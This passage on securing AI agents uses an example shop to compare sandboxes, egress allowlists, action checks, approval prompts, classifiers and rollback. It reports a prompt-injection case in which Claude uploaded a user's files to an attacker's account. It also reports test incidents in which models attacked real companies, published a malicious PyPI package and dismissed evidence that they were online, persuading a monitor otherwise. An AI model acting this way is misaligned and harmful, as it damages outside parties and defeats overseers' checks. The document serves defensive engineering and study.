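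These steps establish where the data goes, but not what the program does there. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report about Cowork, which has to contact `api.anthropic.com` to work. In the reported attack, a file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

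Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant". Allowing a destination allows every function that anyone can use there, including functions the company never considered. Narrowing the permissions of the agent's own token doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker supplied a different token. An overseer who estimated the possible damage from the agent's credentials would also have missed this risk.

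Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the VM, which reads traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests with that VM's own session token. The proxy had to be inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer's program. The drawback is that code that gained full control of the VM could try to tamper with the proxy. Anthropic also notes that the hypervisor and gVisor held up well, while the allowlist proxy that failed was one Anthropic had built itself. For this reason, it advises others to be wary of custom components.

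Claude Code and Docker's agent sandboxes have similar limits. Their network filters check domains but don't inspect the traffic, according to documentation from Anthropic and Docker. Both companies warn that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` could let an agent leak data, because the site hosts content from many users. The shop would face the same risk if it allowed its mail provider's domain so that the agent could send apologies. A hidden instruction could then get the agent to email the customer list to a stranger.

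How precisely an allowlist can restrict network access depends on how the host system is divided. In the distributed shop, billing, orders, inventory and payroll can each have a separate network address, so the shop can allow the first three and leave out payroll. The monolith has one address, so an allowlist that works by destination permits either all of its functions or none. A gateway in front of the monolith can provide the same precision by checking the operation as well as the address. *Sandlock* recommends similarly detailed rules for the methods and paths of web requests.

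As with credentials, the difference is greater if the agent can change the application's own code. Any code in the monolith can connect to the payment company, the mail provider and every supplier. If each service has its own egress rules, code in the inventory service can make only the connections that inventory needs.

### Test environments that were online by mistake

Even a well-isolated sandbox is of little use if someone leaves its network connection open. This happened in the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, after the transcript searches described earlier. In each test, Claude had to find secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it was online because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the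 setup. Anthropic says that neither company knew this until the search in July.

Models have also escaped sandboxes by exploiting software flaws, but Claude didn't need such a flaw to get online here, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site for Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,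 but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls the company name an oversight. Staff had checked that the name was fictional but missed the little-known website that used it. The instructions gave the model internal addresses to look at, and it kept to them in the vast majority of runs. Semafor reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, so the problem wasn't specific to Claude.

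Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to detect. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Because the tests themselves consisted of cyberattacks, a monitor that looks for attacks would have flagged almost every run. These reasons explain only why it was hard to judge what the models were doing. If a test is supposed to be offline, a single successful connection to a public address is a fault, regardless of why the model made it. A sensor at the network boundary could have raised an alarm about that connection without using the transcript.

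Such a sensor also doesn't depend on the agent's account of its situation. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic revised this in September, after finding that the models had tended to dismiss strong evidence that they were on the real internet. The PyPI case was the incident that Anthropic's monitors for stored transcripts would have missed. The model's reasoning in that case persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated, but a log of connections to public addresses would have been evidence against this.

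Anthropic admitted at the end of August that it had "been largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the environment. It had started a company-wide security effort in April, which among other things set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but this effort had missed evaluations. After the incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and introduced several changes, which it also asked outside testers of its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to adopt:

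- **Closed networks by default.** The sandbox can connect only to the model's own service, and the keys for that service stay outside it.
- **Checks before each run.** Testers verify that the sandbox is closed. Before they begin a set of tests, they also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
- **Clearer prompts.** A prompt should say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access. The instruction still makes sense if the configuration is wrong.
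- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise alerts a person and ends the run if the model exceeds them.

Anthropic also moved its own high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. It reviewed recent internal tests and found other configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

Extra layers help most if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of two checks misses an open connection in one of every 100 faulty environments. If their errors are independent, both miss it in only one of every 10,000. But if both checks read the same configuration file and the file is wrong, the second adds almost nothing. The shop should therefore test its sandbox by trying to connect from inside the sandbox to an outside server, as well as by reading the settings.

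Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use it. Semafor reports, though, that Irregular has since cut off access entirely for the models it tests. Checking that the sandbox is closed can't protect a test that is meant to be online. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which it was deliberately given access. For such tests, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model exceeds its limits.

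## Checking actions before they take effect

Since a sandbox can't prevent a wrongful credit, the shop also needs a check that examines each request before billing carries it out. The check can be a fixed rule, a model or a person. It can't stop actions that bypass it, and it can't reliably judge an action if the request doesn't show what the action will do.

### Requirements from the 1970s

Engineers worked out what such a check needs long before AI agents existed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, addressed a problem of the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study proposed a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

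- **Always invoked.** No program can reach the data without passing the check.
- **Tamper-proof.** The programs it checks can't change it.
- **Small.** People can analyse and test all of it.

GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, failed to meet this standard. It suspended its memory checks while working on a user's behalf, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely. Testers had already broken into it several times.

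In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argue that the code that checks actions should be small because somebody has to inspect it line by line. Normal use doesn't reveal ways around the check, since users rarely look for them. They also require every access to be checked, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, a principle they call complete mediation. Claude Code did not meet this requirement at start-up. Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file contained a command, and Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

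Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism about programs that remember the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. A "don't ask again" button creates a similar risk. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have clicked that button for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts. If the saved approval covers every Python program, the agent can write a new program and run it unchecked.

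An agent can also tamper with a check by editing the check's settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents can freely edit files in the user's project folders but always need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because those writes could change the agents' permissions.

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, checks an agent's actions in a separate process that the agent can't modify. To test the check, Fokou bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to it, as if an attacker had taken full control of the agent. With default settings, the check blocked 98.9% of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

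### Gateways, service calls and function calls

In the distributed shop, a gateway can check the agent's requests, and proxies can check the requests that services send each other. Neither can intervene in function calls inside a monolith.

For the complaints agent, this difference needn't matter. The agent runs outside the monolith and can only send requests to it. If the shop gives the agent access only through a defined interface, with operations such as "issue credit", one gateway in front of the monolith can check every request. Anderson similarly concluded that, even with the insecure computers of 1972, a database query system could be secure if its builders were trustworthy and its users could only make queries, not write programs.

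Other kinds of access let an agent avoid the gateway:

| What the agent can do | Monolith behind a gateway | Microservices behind a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| **Send requests to the gateway** | The gateway checks them | The gateway checks them |
| **Log in to a database directly** | No check outside the database | No check outside that database |
| **Send requests to an internal address** | No check, if the application accepts them | No check, if the service accepts them |
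| **Change the application's code** | Its code can call any function | Its code can call any function in that service, but proxies can check calls to other services |

The distributed shop has more internal addresses to protect. If billing accepts requests from any machine on the internal network, an agent that finds billing's address can skip the gateway. Each service should therefore refuse requests without proof that they passed through the gateway, and with thirty services, the shop has to configure this check correctly on every one.

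An enforced check holds even when an agent keeps trying to get past it, unlike the written rules that the agent at PocketOS broke. In a test in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a coding agent trying to clear a lock called an operation that purges a calendar. The check blocked the operation seven times, even though the agent tried every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup file.

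But a gateway usually has too little information to tell whether a credit is justified. Tallam treats a service mesh, the layer of proxies between services, as a way to enforce decisions only on the network. The mesh can establish that the complaints agent may call billing, but not that the shop owes 40 euros to customer 8812, because that requires the order and the complaint. In the monolith, the billing code can read and lock both in the same transaction that issues the credit. In the distributed shop, the check has to query other services first, and the order may change before the credit is issued.

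Like a monitor that reads each action separately, a gateway can miss a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file. Tallam argues that the check must therefore keep track of what happened earlier in the session. For instance, it could block the agent from sending anything outside the company once the agent has read confidential data.

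### One credit in four forms

The form of a request also determines how much a reviewer can verify. The agent could issue the 40-euro credit in any of these ways:

| Form | The action | What a reviewer could verify from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Typed operation** | `issue_credit(customer=8812, euros=40, complaint=7731)` | The recipient, the amount and the complaint |
| **Database query** | `UPDATE balances SET credit = credit + 40 WHERE customer = 8812` | The table, the row and the change, but not the reason |
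| **Shell command** | `python3 fix_balance.py 8812 40` | The script's name and two numbers |
| **Clicks** | Click at (412, 310), type "40", click at (655, 520) | Almost nothing without a picture of the screen |

Each field in a typed operation has a name and accepts one kind of value, so a short program can enforce the shop's limits on credits. The reviewer still has to trust that the operation does only what its name suggests.

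The query is precise, but without the part that begins with `WHERE`, it would give every customer 40 euros. A program can guard against this by counting the matching rows before it runs the query. The database may also have triggers, which make further changes automatically and don't appear in the query.

A reviewer can judge the shell command only by reading the script and everything it calls. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for rebuilding a program. A file in each project defines what "clean" means, so the command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another. An edit to a file is easier to judge, because the request itself contains the change.

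A check on one tool or command can fail if the agent can get the same result another way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the shell, so an agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool could print it with `cat`. In 52, a filter that searched commands for dangerous words failed because it checked the command's text instead of its effect. For example, blocking the delete command `rm` doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the same file.

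Clicks are the hardest actions to check. The reviewer needs a screenshot for every step to verify, for example, that the right customer's page is open and that the last button says "Confirm". If the page changes after the screenshot, the click may hit a different button.

Microservices usually already have interfaces for other programs, whereas an old monolith may have only screens for staff, which an agent would have to click through. But developers can add typed operations to a monolith, and a microservice's interface can be too general to help a reviewer. For example, a reviewer learns little more from a call to an "update record" operation that accepts any field than from the database query itself.

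The form also limits which rules a company can enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language with the product's built-in permission controls. Those controls can't express "never commit secrets", because they don't inspect file contents. They also can't express a rule that lets a program read a database field but never write to it. The shop could enforce the second rule by offering the agent an operation that reads the field and none that writes to it.

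### What previews leave out

When a request doesn't reveal enough, the agent can prepare a change for review without making it final. Each way of doing this has gaps:

| Method | What the reviewer gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposed code change** | The lines added and removed, and usually test results | How the code behaves with live data and real traffic |
| **Infrastructure preview** | A list of the servers and databases that a tool would create, change or delete | The data inside them, and anything the tool doesn't manage |
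| **Dry run** | The actions a program predicts it would take | Effects its developers forgot to include, and other services' responses |
| **Delayed sending** | The full email and its recipient | Whether the email will still be accurate when it goes out |

Previewing a change can also cause harm. In July, an agent emptied a personal website's database while it was still planning a change, because the planning step wiped the database it was given.

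Previews become outdated too. If a reviewer approves an infrastructure change at 2:05 and the agent applies it at 3:00, someone may have moved live data onto a server that was empty when the reviewer looked. The shop should apply exactly the change the reviewer approved, and only if the system is still in the state the preview described.

A monolith with one database makes some previews easy. The application can make all three changes for the complaint in one transaction, show the results, and then either save or discard them. If a clerk has to decide, the application should store the proposed changes and check them again after approval, because keeping the transaction open would make other requests for the same rows wait. In the distributed shop, billing, orders and inventory must each support a similar preview.

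Wu and colleagues built Caper, which previews shell commands by actually running them. It works in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and records its system calls.
3. A second model reads a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted, and compares these with the user's request.
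4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

They tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same command but a harmless tool. Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the second model read only the conversation and the command, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report of observed effects, harm fell to 7.8% and the model blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. The text-only check did worse because it couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of task apart, not because it was too lenient.

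Caper's preview covers only what happens inside the container. If the agent ran the shop's old stock script, the report would show the write to the price file and the attempts to reach the supplier and the database. It wouldn't show the new stock count, because the database is on another machine. The preview also covers just one run, so the report could be misleading if a script behaves differently when it detects a sandbox.

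### What people do with approval prompts

Many companies rely on a person for the final check, but Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that this person often doesn't examine the request closely. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and in August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since most requests are probably harmless. But users do reject some requests, including 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, although they may have done so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach.

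A controlled study gives stronger evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than a developer whose data is at risk.

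In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also report becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. The study suggests that prompts should state whether the user could recover from the action.

One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent could work inside the sandbox largely without asking. This gives users more time to review each remaining prompt, although the figure doesn't show whether they use it.

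Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new users. The extra interruptions probably don't make up for the missing checks, because they depend on the user noticing a problem, and a deletion may be over before anyone can react.

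### When a model approves

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's actions before they run. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip this check. For everything else, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could bias its decision, or tool results, which could contain hidden instructions.

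This protects the classifier but limits what it can judge. If the shop's agent looks up the complaint with a tool, the classifier doesn't receive the customer's description of the missing lamp. It could block a credit to a stranger's account but couldn't confirm that customer 8812 deserves one, so the shop would still need a billing rule that checks the order.

In its first published tests, the classifier caught about 83% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 91%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

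If an agent takes 100,000 actions and 100 of them are overeager, a 17% miss rate means the classifier lets about 17 of those through. It also wrongly blocks about 400 legitimate actions. If the misses are independent, an agent that attempts ten overeager actions has an 84% chance of completing at least one (1 − 0.83¹⁰). The shop therefore still needs to limit what the agent's credentials allow.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. People could easily make the same mistake with a vague instruction to "sort out" a complaint.

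The miss rate varies enormously with the test:

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| **52 real overeager actions** | 17% |
| **1,000 invented attempts to leak data** | 5.7% |
| **The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers** | 11% |
| **128 deliberately ambiguous requests** | 81% |

The last figure comes from an independent test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which skip the classifier. Skipping it is usually reasonable, because developers can review and reverse edits to a project. But if the shop automatically applies changes to a settings file, the edit takes effect in the live system before anyone has checked it.

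The classifier still did better than people in the study with 1,053 testers. It blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers stopped only six, so adding an inattentive person after the classifier would have achieved very little. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

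### Who can judge a prompt, and how long it takes

Anthropic considers approval prompts workable for Claude Code because most of its users are developers who can read shell commands. It doesn't expect the office workers who use Cowork to be able to read them. The command `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders, but a clerk like Keller would probably have to guess what it does. Keller is much better placed than a programmer to judge an action such as "Give customer 8812 a credit of 40 euros for a missing lamp".

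Hossain and colleagues tested how the information in a prompt affects decisions. They divided 80 volunteers among four designs and had each person judge six safe and six unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| **The exact arguments as well** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
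| **Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| **The same facts, organised around the action's consequence** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last design would show that the agent had built the attachment from full invoice rows. More information clearly helped, but the last design's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. The results are probably better than a company would get in practice, because half of the requests were unsafe and the volunteers had reason to be suspicious. When Anthropic hid one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, people caught it far less often.

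Careful review is slow. If the shop's agent settles 200 complaints a day with four actions each, and a clerk spends 33 seconds on every action, the reviews take more than seven hours. One prompt per complaint would take under two hours at the same speed, though a prompt covering four actions would take longer to read. Automated checks are much faster. Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command. Prompts for complaints that arrive at night may also wait until morning for an answer.

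*Aegis OS* (2026) reduces the number of prompts by letting a coding agent work on a private copy of the files and asking for approval once, when the agent wants to save the result. In 50 test tasks with 1,500 tool calls, this cut prompts by 94%, from about 860 to 50. The paper assumes that a person needs five seconds for each prompt, or about four minutes for all 50. Hossain's volunteers took 33 seconds per prompt. At that rate, the 50 prompts would take almost half an hour, and the original 860 would take roughly eight hours.

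The shop can do the same for complaints if it can hold all of the agent's changes until a clerk approves them. The monolith can keep the proposed credit, order status and stock count together in one table. In the distributed shop, a coordinating service would have to hold the three requests and the email. If the inventory service rejected its request after the clerk had approved the changes and billing had issued the credit, the shop would have made only some of the approved changes.

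## Undoing what an agent has done

Suppose a clerk approves all four changes for the missing lamp, billing issues the credit, and inventory then rejects the stock correction. The shop has to take back a credit it has already issued. It has to do the same if someone discovers a week later that both lamps had arrived after all. A more capable agent would make fewer such mistakes, but it couldn't reverse them any more easily. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that how hard an action is to undo depends on the tools the agent used. Engineers can make an agent's work easier to undo only by changing the tools or by leaving hard-to-reverse steps until the end.

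### One transaction in the monolith

In the monolith, a single tool for settling complaints can put all its writes into one transaction:

```
BEGIN
  credit of customer 8812:   0 -> 40
  order status:              delivered -> partly delivered
  stock count of the lamp:   11 -> 12
  email queue:               add the apology
COMMIT
```

The changes are provisional until the last line, and with ordinary settings no other user can see them before then. If the stock change fails, the database discards all four changes, including the email, because the tool only adds it to a queue in the same database. A separate program sends the email after the transaction has finished.

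Once the last line has run, the database has nothing left to cancel. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* with a database tool for agents. The tool made each update final before replying, so there was no open transaction for a later cancellation command to undo. The same would happen in the monolith if the agent had separate tools for the credit, the order and the stock count.

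The monolith, like the distributed shop, needs compensation to correct a finished transaction. But it can remove the credit, restore the order status and lower the stock count in one new transaction, so nobody sees the changes only partly reversed. It can also check in that transaction whether the customer has already spent the credit.

This advantage applies only to what is in the database. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a single agent task may edit local files, add rows to a database, change configuration files and call a web service. Each of these keeps old versions in its own way, or not at all.

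### A saga across services

The distributed shop can't update three databases in one ordinary transaction, so it would probably use a saga. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for long transactions that would otherwise have blocked other users of a database, and engineers now use them across services. A saga divides the work into steps that each take effect immediately, and each step has a compensation, which is an action that offsets it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order.

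In the shop, T1 issues the credit, T2 changes the order status, T3 raises the stock count and T4 sends the apology. If inventory rejects T3, the data changes like this:

| Step | Credit | Order status | Stock count |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 euros | Delivered | 11 |
| **T1: issue the credit** | 40 euros | Delivered | 11 |
| **T2: change the status** | 40 euros | Partly delivered | 11 |
| **T3: raise the stock count (fails)** | 40 euros | Partly delivered | 11 |
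| **C2: restore the status** | 40 euros | Delivered | 11 |
| **C1: reverse the credit** | 0 euros | Delivered | 11 |

The first and last states are the same, but other people and programs can act on the states in between. A customer who opens the account page after T1 sees 40 euros and can spend them. If the customer spends 30, C1 can't deduct 40 euros from the remaining 10. The shop then has to allow a negative balance, write off the difference or ask a person to decide.

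A compensation can also fail because billing is offline. The system should then retry it, but if billing reverses the credit and its reply gets lost, a second attempt would deduct another 40 euros. To prevent this, each request needs an identifier, and billing has to ignore a second request with the same one. Identifiers also help when T3 times out and nobody can tell whether the stock count changed.

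Retrying a failed step is sometimes better than reversing the earlier ones. If inventory is offline for only ten minutes and the customer is owed the credit, the shop should keep the credit and retry T3.

Neither design can recall the apology once it is sent. The saga sends it last so that a failure in the first three steps stops it from going out, and the monolith's queue has the same effect. If the shop finds the mistake a week later, it can only send a correction. Vanlightly makes the same point in *Remediation* about an email that the wrong person has already read.

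Sagas suit agents less well than they suit ordinary software, because developers don't know an agent's steps in advance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that SagaLLM, a system for planning with several agents, has a language model write the compensations when it builds the workflow. This is flexible, but somebody then has to check that the compensations are correct. The shop could instead have its developers write a compensation for each tool, such as `reverse_credit` for `issue_credit`. The harness would record every call, and a separate program could later reverse the calls, whatever order the agent had made them in.

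*Tracking State Footprints* proposes something similar on a larger scale. Every task would carry a transaction identifier into each system it touches. To cancel the task, a coordinating program would restore a saved version where one exists and run a compensation everywhere else. It would have to do this without undoing changes that other agents had since made to the same data. The proposal leaves open whether to cancel a whole task or only part of it, and when to let the agent repair its own mistake. Vanlightly also asks whether the agent or something outside it should do the repair. For the shop, a separate program seems safer, because an agent that misread the complaint may also get the repair wrong.

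A saga usually starts its compensations when a step fails. A step that issues a wrongful credit doesn't fail, so the shop has to keep the list of steps and compensations at least until someone has reviewed the completed work.

### Snapshots, branches and event logs

If a change has no compensation, the shop may still have a copy of the earlier data. The simplest kind is a snapshot, which preserves everything as it was at one moment. Suppose the shop takes one at 2:00, the agent issues a credit to the wrong customer at 2:05, and other work continues:

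| Time | What happens | Customer's balance |
|---|---|---|
| **2:00** | The shop takes a snapshot | 0 euros |
| **2:05** | The agent issues the wrongful credit | 40 euros |
| **2:20** | A clerk refunds 25 euros for another order | 65 euros |
| **2:40** | The customer spends 30 euros | 35 euros |

Restoring the snapshot at 3:00 would set the balance to zero. It would remove the wrongful credit, but also the refund and the record of the purchase. Without the agent's mistake, the balance would have been 25 − 30, or −5 euros, so the shop can't correct it just by restoring an earlier balance.

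In the monolith, one snapshot covers credits, orders and stock at the same moment, so the restored data is consistent. But restoring it also returns every other customer's data to 2:00. The distributed shop can restore billing alone, but billing may then lack credits that the order service has on record. If it restores all three databases from snapshots taken at different times, they may contradict each other. In either design, the shop can instead load the snapshot into a separate database and copy back only the rows it needs.

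A version history keeps the old values of individual rows or files, with the time and author of each change. The shop can use it to find the agent's credit and reverse only that change. The history takes up more space and works only for data whose history somebody decided to keep.

An event log goes further by storing the changes themselves and calculating the current balance from them. In the example, the log contains +40, +25 and −30. The shop can add a fourth entry of −40, or recalculate the balance without the wrongful credit. Both give −5 euros, and the log shows how the negative balance arose. A person still has to decide whether to ask the customer for the money. The program that recalculates the balance must also not repeat outside actions, or it might send every old email again.

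A database branch lets an agent work on a copy, so its mistakes don't affect the live database. Many branching systems share unchanged data with the original, so creating a branch is fast and takes little space. The agent changes the branch, a reviewer compares it with the original, and the shop either discards the branch or applies its changes to the live database. The monolith needs one branch, while the distributed shop needs one for each service. The distributed shop also needs test copies of the services, connected to those branches instead of the live databases.

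Applying the agent's changes to the live data is harder than creating the branch. If the live balance has changed since the agent started, copying the branch over it would erase the newer change. A branch also doesn't isolate the agent's actions on outside systems. If the agent's test environment has the real mail provider's key, discarding the branch won't recall the emails the agent sent.

### Restoring the agent and restoring the world

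A harness can save a checkpoint containing the agent's conversation and the results of its tool calls. Zhai and colleagues distinguish this checkpoint from the state of the world. The harness can always cut the conversation back to an earlier point, but it can reverse the agent's actions only where the outside systems allow it.

Restoring only the agent's conversation or only billing's database causes new errors. Suppose the agent issues the 40-euro credit and crashes before the harness saves billing's reply. The harness restores the last checkpoint, which was saved before the credit. The agent then issues the credit again, so the customer gets 80 euros in credit. If the shop instead restores billing's database but not the conversation, the agent tells the customer about a credit that no longer exists.

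An identifier on each request prevents the double credit only if the restored agent sends the same identifier again. A language model may write the request slightly differently the second time, with a new identifier and timestamp, and the billing system would treat it as a new credit. The harness could avoid this by deriving the identifier from the complaint number and the action.

*ACRFence* (2026) addresses the problem at the point where the agent's tool calls leave the harness. It keeps a log of irreversible calls. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log, and there are three possible outcomes:

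- **The same action.** If the amount and the recipient match, ACRFence returns the recorded reply and doesn't repeat the action.
- **A different action.** If the agent now wants to pay someone else, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier one and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the work.
- **A used credential.** If the call relies on a credential that the agent has already used up, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

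The model ignores details that change from one attempt to the next, such as request numbers. Developers therefore don't have to describe every tool by hand, but the protection depends on the model's judgement. If a customer had two valid complaints about 40-euro lamps, the model could mistake the second credit for a repeat of the first.

The record of an agent's actions also has to survive the failure that people need it to recover from. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes DeepSeek Harness, which runs all its components in one process and keeps its session log in that process. In the paper's tests, it lost every session in which the researchers caused a fault. A monolithic harness can avoid this by writing its log to storage outside the process.

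A user may also change an instruction while the agent is working. Suppose Keller, the clerk, decides after T3 that the credit should be 20 euros. The method proposed by Zhai and colleagues finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and can't be exactly undone. It then cuts the conversation back to just before that action, reverses everything done since, and continues. Because the credit came first, the agent has to redo all three steps, whereas it would have to redo only the credit if that had come third.

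In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the method produced results about as good as starting again from the beginning, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. This suggests that the order of an agent's actions is worth planning, although simulated compensations don't fail in the ways real ones do.

Overseers may not realise how little a checkpoint covers. As Yang, Pu and colleagues write in *Task-State Governance* (2026), "a checkpoint is not time travel." Their system, TaskVM, operates ordinary applications through the screen and cannot roll them back. Before a rollback, a window lists the steps TaskVM would restore and flags the effects it can't compensate for automatically. In a study with 37 people, users felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM than with a chat interface. The agent's actions were the same in both conditions, so the study did not measure whether users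 recovered more.

### Five classes of reversibility

Whether an overseer needs to check an action beforehand depends partly on whether anyone can undo it afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, which could apply to the shop as follows:

| Class | Meaning | Example in the shop | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0: no effect** | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading an order | Act |
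| **R1: restorable** | The earlier state can return exactly | Editing an internal note that has a version history | Act, then notify |
| **R2: compensable** | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Issuing a small credit | Ask, or work within a budget |
| **R3: hard to recover** | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Locking a clerk's account | Ask every time |
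| **R4: irreversible** | Nobody can recall or offset the effect | Sending a customer's address to a stranger | Never act alone |

R1 requires that a complete record of the earlier state exists, that the agent or person responsible can restore that state without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or used the changed state. An audit trail can meet the first requirement and still fail the other two. For instance, the shop may have an exact record of the old stock count, but if its website displays the new one, a customer may already have ordered a lamp the shop doesn't have.

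Researchers can disagree about which class an action belongs in. Zhai and colleagues use a similar scale with four levels and treat a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. The first view suits a mistaken apology, which a correction largely repairs, but only the second makes sense for an email with the customer list attached.

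Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools that 20 servers offer to agents through the Model Context Protocol. AI systems helped them draft and audit the labels. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By these fairly strict standards, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4, the least reversible class.

Many tools already have labels that indicate whether they only read data, whether they may destroy something and whether they interact with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these labels with their own classifications for 481 tools, and 118 differed. The tool's label implied a more severe class in 85 cases and a less severe one in 33. Ten tools that they considered irreversible were labelled read-only.

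Part of the disagreement comes from the protocol, whose labels can't express that an action is compensable. In 61 cases, the choice of label would have changed whether an agent had to ask for approval. With the tools' own labels, 20 of these actions would have run without the approval that the new labels required, and 41 would have triggered an unnecessary request.

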